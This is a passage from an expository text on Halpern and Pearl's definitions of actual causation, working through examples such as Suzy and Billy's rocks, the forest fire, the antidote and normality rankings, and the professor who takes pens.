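*S*₂ = max(*S*₁, *H*₂)

In fact nothing hits the bottle at the later time, so *H*₂ = 0. If we hold *H*₂ at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, all four variables are 0 and the bottle is whole. Removing Billy's throw again changes nothing else. The model does include the order of the throws, but that is part of the story, not a judgement about causes.

Halpern and Pearl add a man called Joe, who is disappointed on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken and he can't drink his favourite cocktail from it. Suzy's throw caused his disappointment, although without it Billy's rock would have caused the same disappointment at the same time and in the same way. This is a difficulty for Paul's proposal that a cause may work by hastening its effect, because Suzy's throw made the bottle shatter sooner but didn't bring forward Joe's disappointment.

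In 2001 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a test much like the 2015 definition. He looks for an active route, which is a path of variables from cause to effect along which the but-for test succeeds when we hold everything off the path at its actual value. Suzy's route runs from *ST* through *SH* to *BS*. Halpern shows that this test can miss a but-for cause that works along two paths. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps, and the room is bright if either lamp is on. Without the switch, the room would be dark. But to test the path through one lamp, we must hold the other lamp on, and the room stays bright. Neither path is active, so by Hitchcock's test the switch is not a cause of the brightness. The 2015 definition avoids this mistake because it also lets us hold nothing fixed.

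None of these tests uses Lewis's chain, so Halpern and Pearl can give up transitivity. They illustrate this with another of Hall's stories, in which Billy is in hospital with a non-fatal illness. One dose of medicine would cure him, but two would kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not, though she would have if Monday's doctor had forgotten. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat Billy, and that caused him to be alive on Wednesday, since a second dose would have killed him. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive. Without it, he would have had one dose on Tuesday and lived. If we hold fixed that he got nothing on Tuesday, he would have been ill but still alive. The definitions don't give the intuitive answer in every such case. For example, they still count the falling boulder as a cause of the hiker's walking on.

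### The forest fire

We could hold fixed the fact that Billy missed, but in cases of overdetermination every cause runs its full course and there may be no such fact to hold fixed. Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Let *MD* represent whether the match drops, *L* whether lightning strikes, and *FF* whether there is a forest fire.

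If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both the lightning and the match, the equation is *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*). There would have been no fire if either had been missing, so each is a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause under all three definitions.

If the wood is dry and either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). Under the 2015 definition, the lightning alone is not a cause, because without it the match still starts the fire, whether or not we hold *MD* at 1. The match alone is not a cause either, for the same reason. If we set both variables to 0, there is no fire, so the pair *L* = 1 and *MD* = 1 meets AC2. It also meets AC3, because neither member meets AC2 alone. The pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each *part of a cause*. Likewise, when each link in the email with two links has its own variable,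 the two links together are a cause of the flag, and each link is part of that cause.

The 2001 definition makes the match and the lightning separate causes, because it allows contingencies that never happened. It divides the inside variables into two groups, *Z* and *W*, with *X* in *Z*. Halpern and Pearl think of *Z* as the active process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and of *W* as everything else. We may give the variables in *W* any values *w* that we like, but AC2 then has two parts. Part (a) is the but-for test under the chosen contingency:

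(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ

Part (b) restores the candidate cause and keeps the contingency. The outcome must then occur, and must still occur if we put any of the variables in *Z* back to their actual values, which we can call *z*. So whichever subset *Z*′ of *Z* we choose to put back, this must hold:

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*]φ

To show that the lightning caused the fire in the dry forest, we suppose that nobody dropped the match. Then there is no fire without the lightning, which satisfies part (a), and there is a fire with it, which satisfies part (b). The same reasoning shows that the match was also a cause.

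Part (b) excludes Billy's throw. If Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on his throw, so it passes part (a). But *BH* belongs to the process that leads from his throw to the shattering, and its actual value was 0. When we restore that value, Billy throws, nothing hits the bottle, and it does not shatter. No other contingency makes his throw a cause. It can affect the bottle only through *BH*, and only if Suzy's rock does not hit, so restoring *BH* to 0 keeps the bottle intact in every such case.

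Part (b) lets the contingency change variables in *Z* as long as the outcome stays the same. Halpern and Pearl's reason can be seen in a vote. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes, so the count is 2 and the measure passes. To show that one person's vote was a cause, we suppose that the other person voted against. The count is then 1, but the measure still passes. Under a simpler rule that every variable in *Z* stay unchanged, the count would have to stay at 2, and neither vote would be a cause. The example also counts against an earlier definition of Pearl's and one that Hall discussed, because neither definition makes either vote a cause.

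Halpern sees merit in both answers about the dry forest. The earlier definitions match how readily we say that the lightning caused the fire, but they give the same causes in the wet forest and the dry one. The 2015 definition distinguishes the forests, but it makes the lightning only part of a cause in the dry one. Halpern accepts this drawback, and remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the new sense.

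The outcome has to be specified as carefully as the cause. In Halpern and Pearl's version of Bennett's example, heavy rain falls in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain is therefore a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire in May or June, because there would have been one anyway. This agrees with Bennett's own judgement, whereas Lewis's theory of influence did not.

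### The loaded gun

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the 2001 definition allows too much. A prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and shoots his own gun. With a variable for each person's action and *D* for the death, the equation is

*D* = (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C*

where ∨ means "or". In fact *A* loads the gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* shoots, so *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 1 and *D* = 1. Clearly *C* caused the death. It would be odd to say that *A* did too, since nobody fired the gun that *A* loaded.

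Yet *A* = 1 is a cause under the 2001 definition. Take the contingency in which *B* shoots and *C* does not:

| | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contingency, and *A* does not load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contingency, and *A* loads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only *C*'s half of the contingency, and *A* loads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows satisfy parts (a) and (b). The problem is that the contingency removes the real cause of death, *C*'s shot, and adds a shot from *B* that never happened. The last row shows that if we remove *C*'s shot and leave *B* alone, nobody dies even though the gun is loaded.

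In 2005 Halpern and Pearl therefore strengthened part (b) so that the outcome must survive any portion of the contingency:

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W*′ ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*]φ, for every subset *W*′ of *W* and every subset *Z*′ of *Z*

Variables in *W* but outside *W*′ follow their own equations again. The last row of the table violates this condition. No other contingency can make *A* = 1 a cause, because the death depends on *A* only if *B* shoots and *C* does not. The lightning still meets the condition in the dry forest, because it burns the forest with or without the match.

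The 2015 definition needs no part (b), because its contingencies contain only actual values. Restoring *X* to its actual value therefore restores everything that happened, including the outcome. In the loaded-gun example, holding *B* at 0 means *A*'s action has no effect, and the prisoner dies whatever *A* does, whether we leave *C* alone or hold it at 1. *C* = 1 is a but-for cause, because the prisoner would have lived without *C*'s shot.

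### Where the definitions agree and differ

Halpern proved that if *X* = *x* is part of a cause under the 2015 definition, it is a cause under both earlier ones. The dry forest illustrates the idea of the proof. The match and the lightning together form a cause under the 2015 definition. To show that the lightning by itself is a cause under the earlier definitions, we use a contingency in which there is no match. The fire must still occur when the lightning strikes. Otherwise, removing the match alone would have prevented the fire, and the pair would not have been minimal.

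The converse is false, so the earlier definitions find more causes. Halpern illustrates the differences with two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, after which the fish die. The causes depend on how much pollutant is enough to kill the fish:

| Enough to kill the fish | Causes in the 2001 and 2005 definitions | Causes in the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company | Each company |
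| 80 kg | The larger polluter, and perhaps the smaller one | The larger polluter |
| 50 kg | Each company | The two companies together |

In the middle row, whether the smaller polluter is a cause under the earlier definitions depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. If the larger one could have dumped 50 kilograms, the smaller polluter is a cause, because in that case the fish die with its 60 kilograms and live without them. If the larger one could have dumped only 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller polluter is not a cause, since its 60 kilograms make no difference either way. Anyone who uses the earlier definitions must therefore state which other values each variable could have taken, as well as what happened. Under the 2015 definition, the larger polluter's other options don't affect whether the smaller one is a cause. The law would usually treat the smaller polluter as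 a contributing cause, and Halpern says the right answer isn't clear.

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the earlier definitions count each of the 17 votes for the winner as a cause of the victory, but not the other two. If a third candidate also runs and nobody votes for them, the definitions let us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the result 9–2–8. If one of the two people who voted against the winner had also switched to the third candidate, the result would be a 9–1–9 tie. Adding a candidate who receives no votes therefore makes a vote against the winner a cause of the victory.

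The 2015 definition avoids this result. Its causes are the smallest groups of the winner's supporters who could have changed the outcome by voting differently. Seven switches to the runner-up leave the winner ahead by 10–9, but eight make the result 9–10, so any eight of the 17 voters form a cause. (Halpern's paper gives the number as ten, but a group of ten is not minimal.)

### Degree of responsibility

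A voter in a landslide seems to matter less than a voter in a close race, though each is a cause under the earlier definitions. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a number between 0 and 1. If *X* = *x* is not a cause of the outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is 0. Otherwise the degree is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that we must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on *X*. A but-for cause has *k* = 0 and so a degree of 1.

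Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. For one supporter's vote to decide the result, five others must switch, making it 6–5, so each supporter has a degree of 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, nobody else has to switch, and each of the six has a degree of 1. In the election that ended 17–2, seven others must switch before a vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/8. In these elections, the degree is also one divided by the number of voters who together form a cause under the 2015 definition. That number is six in the 11–0 case, one in the 6–5 case and eight in the 17–2 case.

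The degree of responsibility depends on the number of changes needed, not their size. If one company dumped 100 kilograms of pollutant and another dumped 60, and 50 are enough to kill the fish, each company has a degree of 1/2, because the deaths depend on either company's dumping after a single change to the other's.

The degree of responsibility can also depend on which contingencies we are willing to consider. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy a degree of 0. They get 1/2 for Suzy by supposing that Billy did not throw, which is one change. But if we instead hold *BH* at its actual value of 0, no change is needed, and Suzy's degree is 1. The result of 1/2 is right only if we rule out the situation in which Billy throws accurately at a standing bottle and still misses it. Chockler and Halpern mention that one may want to rule it out as unreasonable, yet the 2015 definition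 relies on that same situation to make Suzy's throw a cause in the five-variable model.

*Degree of blame* also takes into account what a person knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define it roughly as the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure is enough to judge whether someone acted wrongly, because both leave out the person's intentions and alternatives.

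### How hard causes are to find

To show that something is not a cause, we must rule out every permitted contingency. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no variables besides the candidate. The 2015 definition lets us hold each one fixed or leave it alone, which gives 2²⁰ contingencies, or about a million. The earlier definitions let us leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Each of these 3.5 billion that passes part (a) needs further checks for part (b).

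Computer scientists compare such problems by how their difficulty grows with the size of the input. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For the 2015 definition, the witness is such a proof, because we can check it by making the changes it lists and solving the equations. Halpern showed that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. No algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. If the candidate contains several facts, we must also establish that no smaller set of them would be enough. The combined task is complete for the class *D*₁ᴾ, in which each problem combines one from NP with one whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

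The earlier definitions are harder to apply. Even if someone proposes the right contingency, part (b) requires us to check it against a number of subsets that can grow exponentially. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, report that deciding causes under the 2001 definition is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. The problem is only NP-complete if every variable has just two values. Checking minimality adds no work under the 2001 definition, because a cause is always a single fact in a model with finitely many variables. Under the 2005 definition, a cause can include several facts. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, showed that the small change prompted by the loaded gun made the problem harder still. It is complete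 for *D*₂ᴾ, which combines a problem in Σ₂ᴾ with a minimality check of matching difficulty.

These results describe the worst case. Eiter and Lukasiewicz found polynomial-time methods for some kinds of model, under certain restrictions. These include models whose equations connect the variables in a tree, and models whose variables form a sequence of layers, as they do when a model describes successive moments in time. They also showed how to remove variables that can't affect the answer, so that the search doesn't have to consider them.

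### Is it the right definition?

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and hopes instead to show that his is useful. His evidence is largely cases like the ones above, in which the definition agrees with what most people would say. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Halpern and Pearl revised the definition when it disagreed with some of the cases. They designed the 2005 version, for example, to handle the loaded gun. The 2015 version has better support, because a single rule, to hold things only at their actual values, excludes both *A*'s loading of the gun and Livengood's losing voters as causes.

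*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing series of proposed definitions and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers would accept several concepts of actual causation instead of looking for one. Hall had already distinguished counterfactual *dependence* from *production*, in which the cause helps to bring about the effect. Halpern and Pearl thought they didn't need the distinction, because part (a) of their earlier definitions captures some of the idea of dependence and part (b) some of the idea of production.

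Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, by contrast, based their definition of actual causation on production and dependence, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). Beckers later defined a cause as a necessary member of a set of facts that is sufficient for the outcome, an idea the legal scholar Richard Wright had developed for the courts. In the dry forest, the match alone is sufficient for the fire, so by this definition it is a cause by itself, not just part of one. In 2025 Beckers extended the approach to models whose equations do not fix a single result.

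Others keep the 2015 definition but change the formal framework behind it. *Causality Without Causal Models* extracts the definition's main features so that they apply to any model with counterfactuals, including models that allow reasoning backwards from effects to causes. In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Lewis's closest worlds to express the 2015 definition without interventions. They prove that the two versions are equivalent for models with yes-or-no variables and no feedback.

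In their version, a world consists of a list of facts and a list of causal rules that the facts obey. One world is at least as close to ours as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps, and differs from our world in no fact in which the other does not also differ. Keeping the outside variables as they were, a set of facts is then an actual cause of an outcome if

- the facts and the outcome are both actual;
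- if all of the facts had been otherwise, the outcome might not have occurred, meaning that it fails in at least one of the closest worlds;
- whatever values we give to only some of those variables, the outcome would still have occurred.

The word "might" replaces the search for a contingency. Suppose Suzy had intended to throw but had not thrown. In one of the closest worlds, only the rule connecting her intention to her throw fails, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. In another, the rule for Billy's hit also fails, so his rock misses and the bottle survives. The second world breaks one more rule, but it keeps the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Neither world is closer to ours than the other, so the bottle might have survived, and Suzy's throw was a cause. If Billy had not thrown, the closest worlds would differ from ours in only one fact, his throw, and the bottle would have shattered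 in all of them.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues therefore get the right answer about Suzy by letting some worlds be incomparable, so a world with an extra broken rule can still be among the closest. Under Lewis's own standard, Billy's rock cannot miss just to preserve that one fact.

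## An antidote to a poison that was never given: what counts as normal, and which variables to include

Halpern and Pearl's definitions depend only on a model's equations and the values of its variables. Two stories that share both therefore have the same causes under these definitions, even when people judge the stories differently.

The best-known example comes from Hitchcock (2007), who adapted it from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and lives. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, expect most people to say that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive.

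### The same equation as the forest fire

Let *N* be 1 if the assassin puts no poison in the coffee, *A* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and *S* be 1 if the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so

*S* = max(*N*, *A*)

The equation for the dry forest was *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*), which is the same with different letters. One table serves for both stories:

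| No poison, or lightning | Antidote, or match | Survival, or fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows what happened in each case. People readily say that the match helped cause the fire, but not that the antidote helped cause the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, after the mathematical word for sameness of structure. It affects every theory that relies on equations alone.

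Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. They let us suppose that the assassin did poison the coffee, in which case the victim lives with the antidote and dies without it. The 2015 definition does not allow this supposition, because the coffee actually contained no poison. Without the antidote, the victim still lives, so the antidote alone is not a cause. But if we remove the antidote and also add the poison, the victim dies, so the antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause, and the antidote is part of it.

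Halpern thinks this is not so unreasonable, though he accepts that intuitions may differ. But it does not fully solve the problem, because if being part of a cause makes the lightning a cause of the dry forest's fire in the ordinary sense, it makes the antidote a cause in that sense too.

A second story of Hitchcock's is harder for the 2015 definition. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the drink, and only when it is safely there does the second add the poison. If *P* is 1 when the second bodyguard adds the poison, then

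*P* = *A*
*S* = max(*A*, 1 − *P*)

If we hold *P* at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. Yet the antidote averted only a danger that it had created. Ordinary preemption, in which an assassin poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned, has the same structure. In that case we hold fixed that the backup did nothing, and rightly conclude that the assassin caused the death.

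### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Hitchcock, Ned Hall, Peter Menzies and Halpern all responded by adding information about what is normal. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it rather than something routine. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 and usually gets home at 6:00. One day, unusually bad traffic delays her until 6:10. We say she was late because of the traffic, not because she left at 5:30 instead of 5:20.

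Halpern and Hitchcock turn this observation into a further condition on causes. They define a *world* as a list of values, one for each inside variable. These values need not obey the equations. They rank worlds by how normal they are, writing *s*′ ⪰ *s* when *s*′ is at least as normal as *s*. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, to what a law, promise or policy requires, or to how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. Two worlds may be *incomparable*, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other.

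The new condition applies to the world *s*′ in which the but-for test succeeds, after we have changed the candidate cause and set up the contingency. It requires that *s*′ ⪰ *s*, where *s* is the actual world. The ranking only limits which counterfactuals can establish a cause, while the equations still determine which ones are true.

Suppose that people do not typically put poison or antidotes in coffee. In the actual world, the coffee contains an antidote and no poison. To show that the antidote was a cause, we need the world in which the coffee contains poison and no antidote. Each world has one typical feature that the other lacks, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat them as incomparable in normality and do not admit the second. The antidote therefore no longer counts as a cause. Neither does the assassin's change of heart, because showing that it was a cause would require the same world,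 so nothing in the model caused the victim to survive. That may be acceptable, since Halpern suggests that an event we expected may not need a cause.

Halpern's 2008 proposal did not yet allow incomparable worlds. It gave every world a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. Coffee with neither substance had rank 0, coffee with one of them had rank 1, and coffee with both had rank 2. Halpern admitted any contingency whose rank was no higher than that of the actual world, and stated that this excluded the coffee with only poison. But that coffee has rank 1, as does the actual coffee, which has only the antidote, so his rule admits the contingency and the antidote remains a cause. He could not fix this by requiring contingencies to be strictly more normal than the actual world. Under that rule, if one candidate beat another by 6 votes to 5 and all ways of voting were equally normal,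 no vote would be a cause of the victory.

In the example of the two conspiring bodyguards, the second bodyguard normally adds poison only if the antidote is already in the drink. A world with poison and no antidote is therefore abnormal, and if we exclude it, the antidote is not a cause. Counting unusual ingredients would make that world look more normal than the actual one, since its drink contains one unusual ingredient and the actual drink contains two. Halpern and Hitchcock call this ranking a subtle mistake because it ignores the fact that *P* depends on *A*.

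### The gardener and the Queen

Lewis eventually allowed absences to be causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because he wanted to say that a gardener's failure to water the plants can cause their death. A familiar difficulty is that the Queen did not water them either. If *G* and *Q* record whether the gardener and the Queen water the flowers, and the weather is hot and dry, the flowers die (*D* = 1) according to

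*D* = 1 − max(*G*, *Q*)

Both variables are 0, and changing either one would have saved the flowers. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause under all three definitions. The ranking separates them:

| | Gardener waters | Queen waters | Flowers | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | No | No | Die | |
| World needed to blame the gardener | Yes | No | Live | More normal |
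| World needed to blame the Queen | No | Yes | Live | Less normal |

What counts as normal has to depend on the situation, so in general we can't replace a ranking by simply declaring some events too far-fetched, such as the Queen watering somebody's flowers. Halpern gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat Billy and forgets. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, but we blame only the assigned doctor. If we declared treatment by another doctor far-fetched once and for all, we could not blame her on a day when Billy was her patient. Halpern instead gives rank 1 to worlds in which the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 to worlds in which nobody does, and rank 3 to worlds in which a different doctor does. When nobody treats Billy, the rule admits worlds of rank 1 but not rank 3.

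Philosophers disagree about omissions even when they agree on every equation. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who does not water a holidaymaker's flowers. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that her omission is a cause, and we can represent their view by ranking inaction as always more normal than action. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept omissions as causes, which requires ranking watering the flowers as at least as normal as not watering them. Sarah McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them, so a promise would change the ranking. The method makes it easier to see what they disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement because it can represent all of their views.

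### Professor Smith takes a pen

Experiments suggest that people's ideas of what is normal influence their judgements about causes. In a 2008 study that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite her reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

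Each participant rated one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did. Both are but-for causes, since the problem would not have arisen if either had taken no pen. But participants agreed with the statement about the professor and disagreed with the one about the assistant. Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose later repeated the experiment with a different scale and added a version in which professors were also allowed to take pens.

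| Average agreement that this person caused the problem | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, scale from −3 to 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, scale from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professors allowed to take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, Knobe and Fraser's averages would be 6.2 and 2.8, a gap of 3.4. The gap in the replication was 1.54, less than half as large but still statistically significant. Participants in the replication were close to neutral about the professor. The last row shows that the assistant's rating rose by about a point when the professor broke no rule, although the assistant had done the same thing. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that people judge causes partly by comparing the candidates with each other.

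They handle this by ranking causes as well as worlds. One cause is better than another if the most normal world that can establish it as a cause is more normal than the most normal world that can establish the other. A world in which the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than one in which the assistant does, so the professor is the better cause. Similarly, if Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, the law treats Anne as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob drops the cigarette out of malice. Anne's behaviour is the same in both cases, but malice is a worse departure from the norm than negligence, so Bob becomes the better cause.

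This explanation needs a rule that we can apply before we know the causes, such as the departmental policy on pens. If the policy had been "don't cause problems", we would have had to decide whether the professor caused the problem before we could say whether he had broken the policy.

In other experiments, nobody breaks a rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2017 study in which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they judged whether one moving object caused another to end up where it did. The participants followed the objects' actual paths but also looked along the path an object would have taken without the collision. This is good evidence that people imagine the alternative while they judge causes, and don't merely describe their judgements that way afterwards.

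Quillien (2020) combines the two ideas in a model of how people judge causes. A person imagines many possible worlds, choosing likely ones more often than unlikely ones, and scores each candidate cause across them. According to the model, we overlook the oxygen when a match starts a fire because we rarely imagine a room without it. Likelihood explains the pen case less easily, because both professors and assistants take pens in the story, and the clearest difference between the two acts is that one is forbidden. To fit this case, the model would have to assume that people imagine permitted acts more often than their frequency warrants.

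These results don't show whether causation itself depends on norms, because Lewis's view and Halpern and Hitchcock's both predict a higher rating for the professor. Lewis thought that an event has many causes, and that we single out one of them as "the" cause for reasons that have nothing to do with causation. On his view, the professor and the assistant were equally causes, and the participants were reporting which one was worth mentioning. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already describe the objective part of the situation, since they specify what would happen under each intervention. They regard actual causation as a more specialised idea, which people use to assign responsibility or decide what to change, and they see no reason to exclude norms from it.

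How much the ratings matter also depends on what a theory of causation is for. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, point out that many researchers require a theory to agree with what untrained people say about particular cases. If we accept that requirement, the ratings of the pen case are evidence against a theory that treats the professor and the assistant alike; otherwise, they are evidence about how people use the word "cause".

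### Where normality gives the wrong answer

A referee worried that Halpern and Hitchcock had made it impossible for a typical event to be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Rosenberg and Glymour give an example in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. A gardener waters her plants as usual and they survive. A world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so Halpern and Hitchcock's rule excludes it, and her watering is not a cause of their survival. Halpern can avoid this by using normality only to rank causes, not to exclude worlds. Her watering then ranks as the best cause, because a world in which she forgets is more normal than one in which the sun does not shine.

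The example of Suzy and Billy is harder, because the 2015 definition relies on a world in which Billy, a good thrower, misses a standing bottle. If that world is abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and the two throws together become the cause. Halpern answers that the world does not seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour object that his only reason for saying so is that he needs it to be normal. They add that ranking the causes does not help, because a world in which neither child throws is even more normal.

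Halpern and Hitchcock seem to apply their ranking unevenly. They assume that variables typically follow the equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which helps exclude the world in which the second bodyguard adds poison without waiting for the antidote. But in the backup assassin case, they admit a world in which neither assassin poisons the drink, even though the equations make the backup act whenever the first does not. Their reason is that poisoning people is wrong and unusual, but no such reason applies to a good thrower who misses a bottle.

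The ranking of causes can also depend on which version of the definition we use. Suppose a lit match ignites some rum on a ship. The ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and an unstable executive at the insurer kills himself. Halpern and Hitchcock take five facts to be atypical: the match, the rum near it, the other flammable material, the insurance and the executive's instability. To show that the match caused the death, we imagine a world without the match but keep the other four facts, since otherwise the death would not depend on the match. To show that the financial loss caused the death, we imagine a world without the loss and return everything except the executive's instability to normal. This world has only one atypical fact, so the loss ranks as a better cause than the distant match, as most people would say. But the 2015 definition lets us hold variables only at their actual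 values. The world without the loss then keeps all five atypical facts, while the world without the match still has four, so the match becomes the better cause.

### Changing the model

Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer think that normality is the wrong remedy. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, they argue that two stories seem to have the same structure only because one of the models represents its story badly, so we should correct that model rather than the definition of causation.

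Halpern and Hitchcock themselves mention a correction of this kind for the antidote, and say that it is arguably preferable to their own method. We add a variable *R* for the chemical reaction in which the antidote neutralises the poison:

*R* = (1 − *N*) × *A*
*S* = max(*N*, *R*)

No reaction took place, so *R* = 0.

| | As it happened | No antidote | Poison, with *R* held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
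| *N* (no poison) | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| *A* (antidote) | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| *R* (reaction) | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| *S* (survival) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows that the absence of poison is now a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. The antidote is not part of a cause, because any set that includes both facts is larger than necessary. The earlier definitions also exclude the antidote. They still let us suppose that there was poison, but they then require the victim to survive even if we restore *R* to 0, and he does not. Adding *R* works the same way as adding Billy's miss did in the bottle example.

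The same step also works where we don't want it to. Halpern adds a variable to the dry forest that is 1 if the match falls and there is no lightning, and makes the fire depend on either the lightning or this new variable. The equations are again identical to those for the coffee. The lightning is now the only cause of the fire, and the arsonist's match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this result desirable, because whoever builds such a model cares only about whether the fire was due to the lightning. But an arsonist's lawyer could build the same model, and the prosecutor could respond with a model that instead adds a variable for lightning without a match, which would make the match the only cause.

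We therefore need rules for which models are fit to use. Blanchard and Schaffer appeal to rules they consider generally accepted, and McDonald collects the principles that everyone adopts before examining some disputed ones. Blanchard and Schaffer, as quoted by McDonald, say we can ask of any model whether "the representation is faithful to reality".

One rule is that different variables must describe distinct events, as Lewis required of causes and effects. This gives us an answer to the lawyer. "Match without lightning" only describes two facts already in the model, whereas neutralising a poison is a further event in the cup, without which no antidote could save anyone.

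The rules also restrict the values of a variable to possibilities we take seriously. Suppose we give the bodyguard a third option, poisoning the coffee himself. If he had done that, the victim would have died, so the antidote becomes a but-for cause of the victim's survival under every definition. We reject this model because nothing in the story suggests he might have done so. But deciding which possibilities are serious is rather like deciding which are normal. Blanchard and Schaffer may have moved judgements about normality to an earlier stage, when we build the model, rather than removed them.

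A model must also have enough variables to represent the differences that matter. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang whose leader orders the others to join him in a murder. They always obey, everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have been enough. If the model has one variable for the leader's behaviour and one for his followers', the 2015 definition makes the leader the only cause of the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Their model, however, combines the leader's order and his shot in one variable. If we separate them, the order is a but-for cause and all the shots together are another cause, so every follower's shot is part of a cause.

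But the extra structure in a model must not already specify the cause. We could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's by giving the bottle variable three values: intact, broken by Suzy's rock, and broken by Billy's. Halpern says this "borders on cheating", because we would have to know the cause before we could assign the value.

Finally, a verdict should still hold when we add more variables. The claim that the antidote was part of a cause fails this test because it no longer holds when we include the reaction. The claim that Suzy's throw broke the bottle does better, since it held both in a model with variables for hits and in one with variables for separate times. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* aims for a theory in which causation never varies with the choice of model, but it also makes the default value of each variable part of the model. Without such a theory, we can show that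 a verdict is unstable by finding one variable that overturns it, but we can't try every variable someone might add.

Better models help less with omissions. We can leave the Queen out of the model, but a model that covers all of a hospital's patients needs variables for all its doctors. Those variables are distinct, and it was a serious possibility for each doctor to treat Billy. But only one of them had the job of treating him, which is the kind of fact a normality ranking represents. Fischer also defends default values against Blanchard and Schaffer, using an example about search and rescue missions to argue that these values help clarify what people disagree about.

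### The stolen cake

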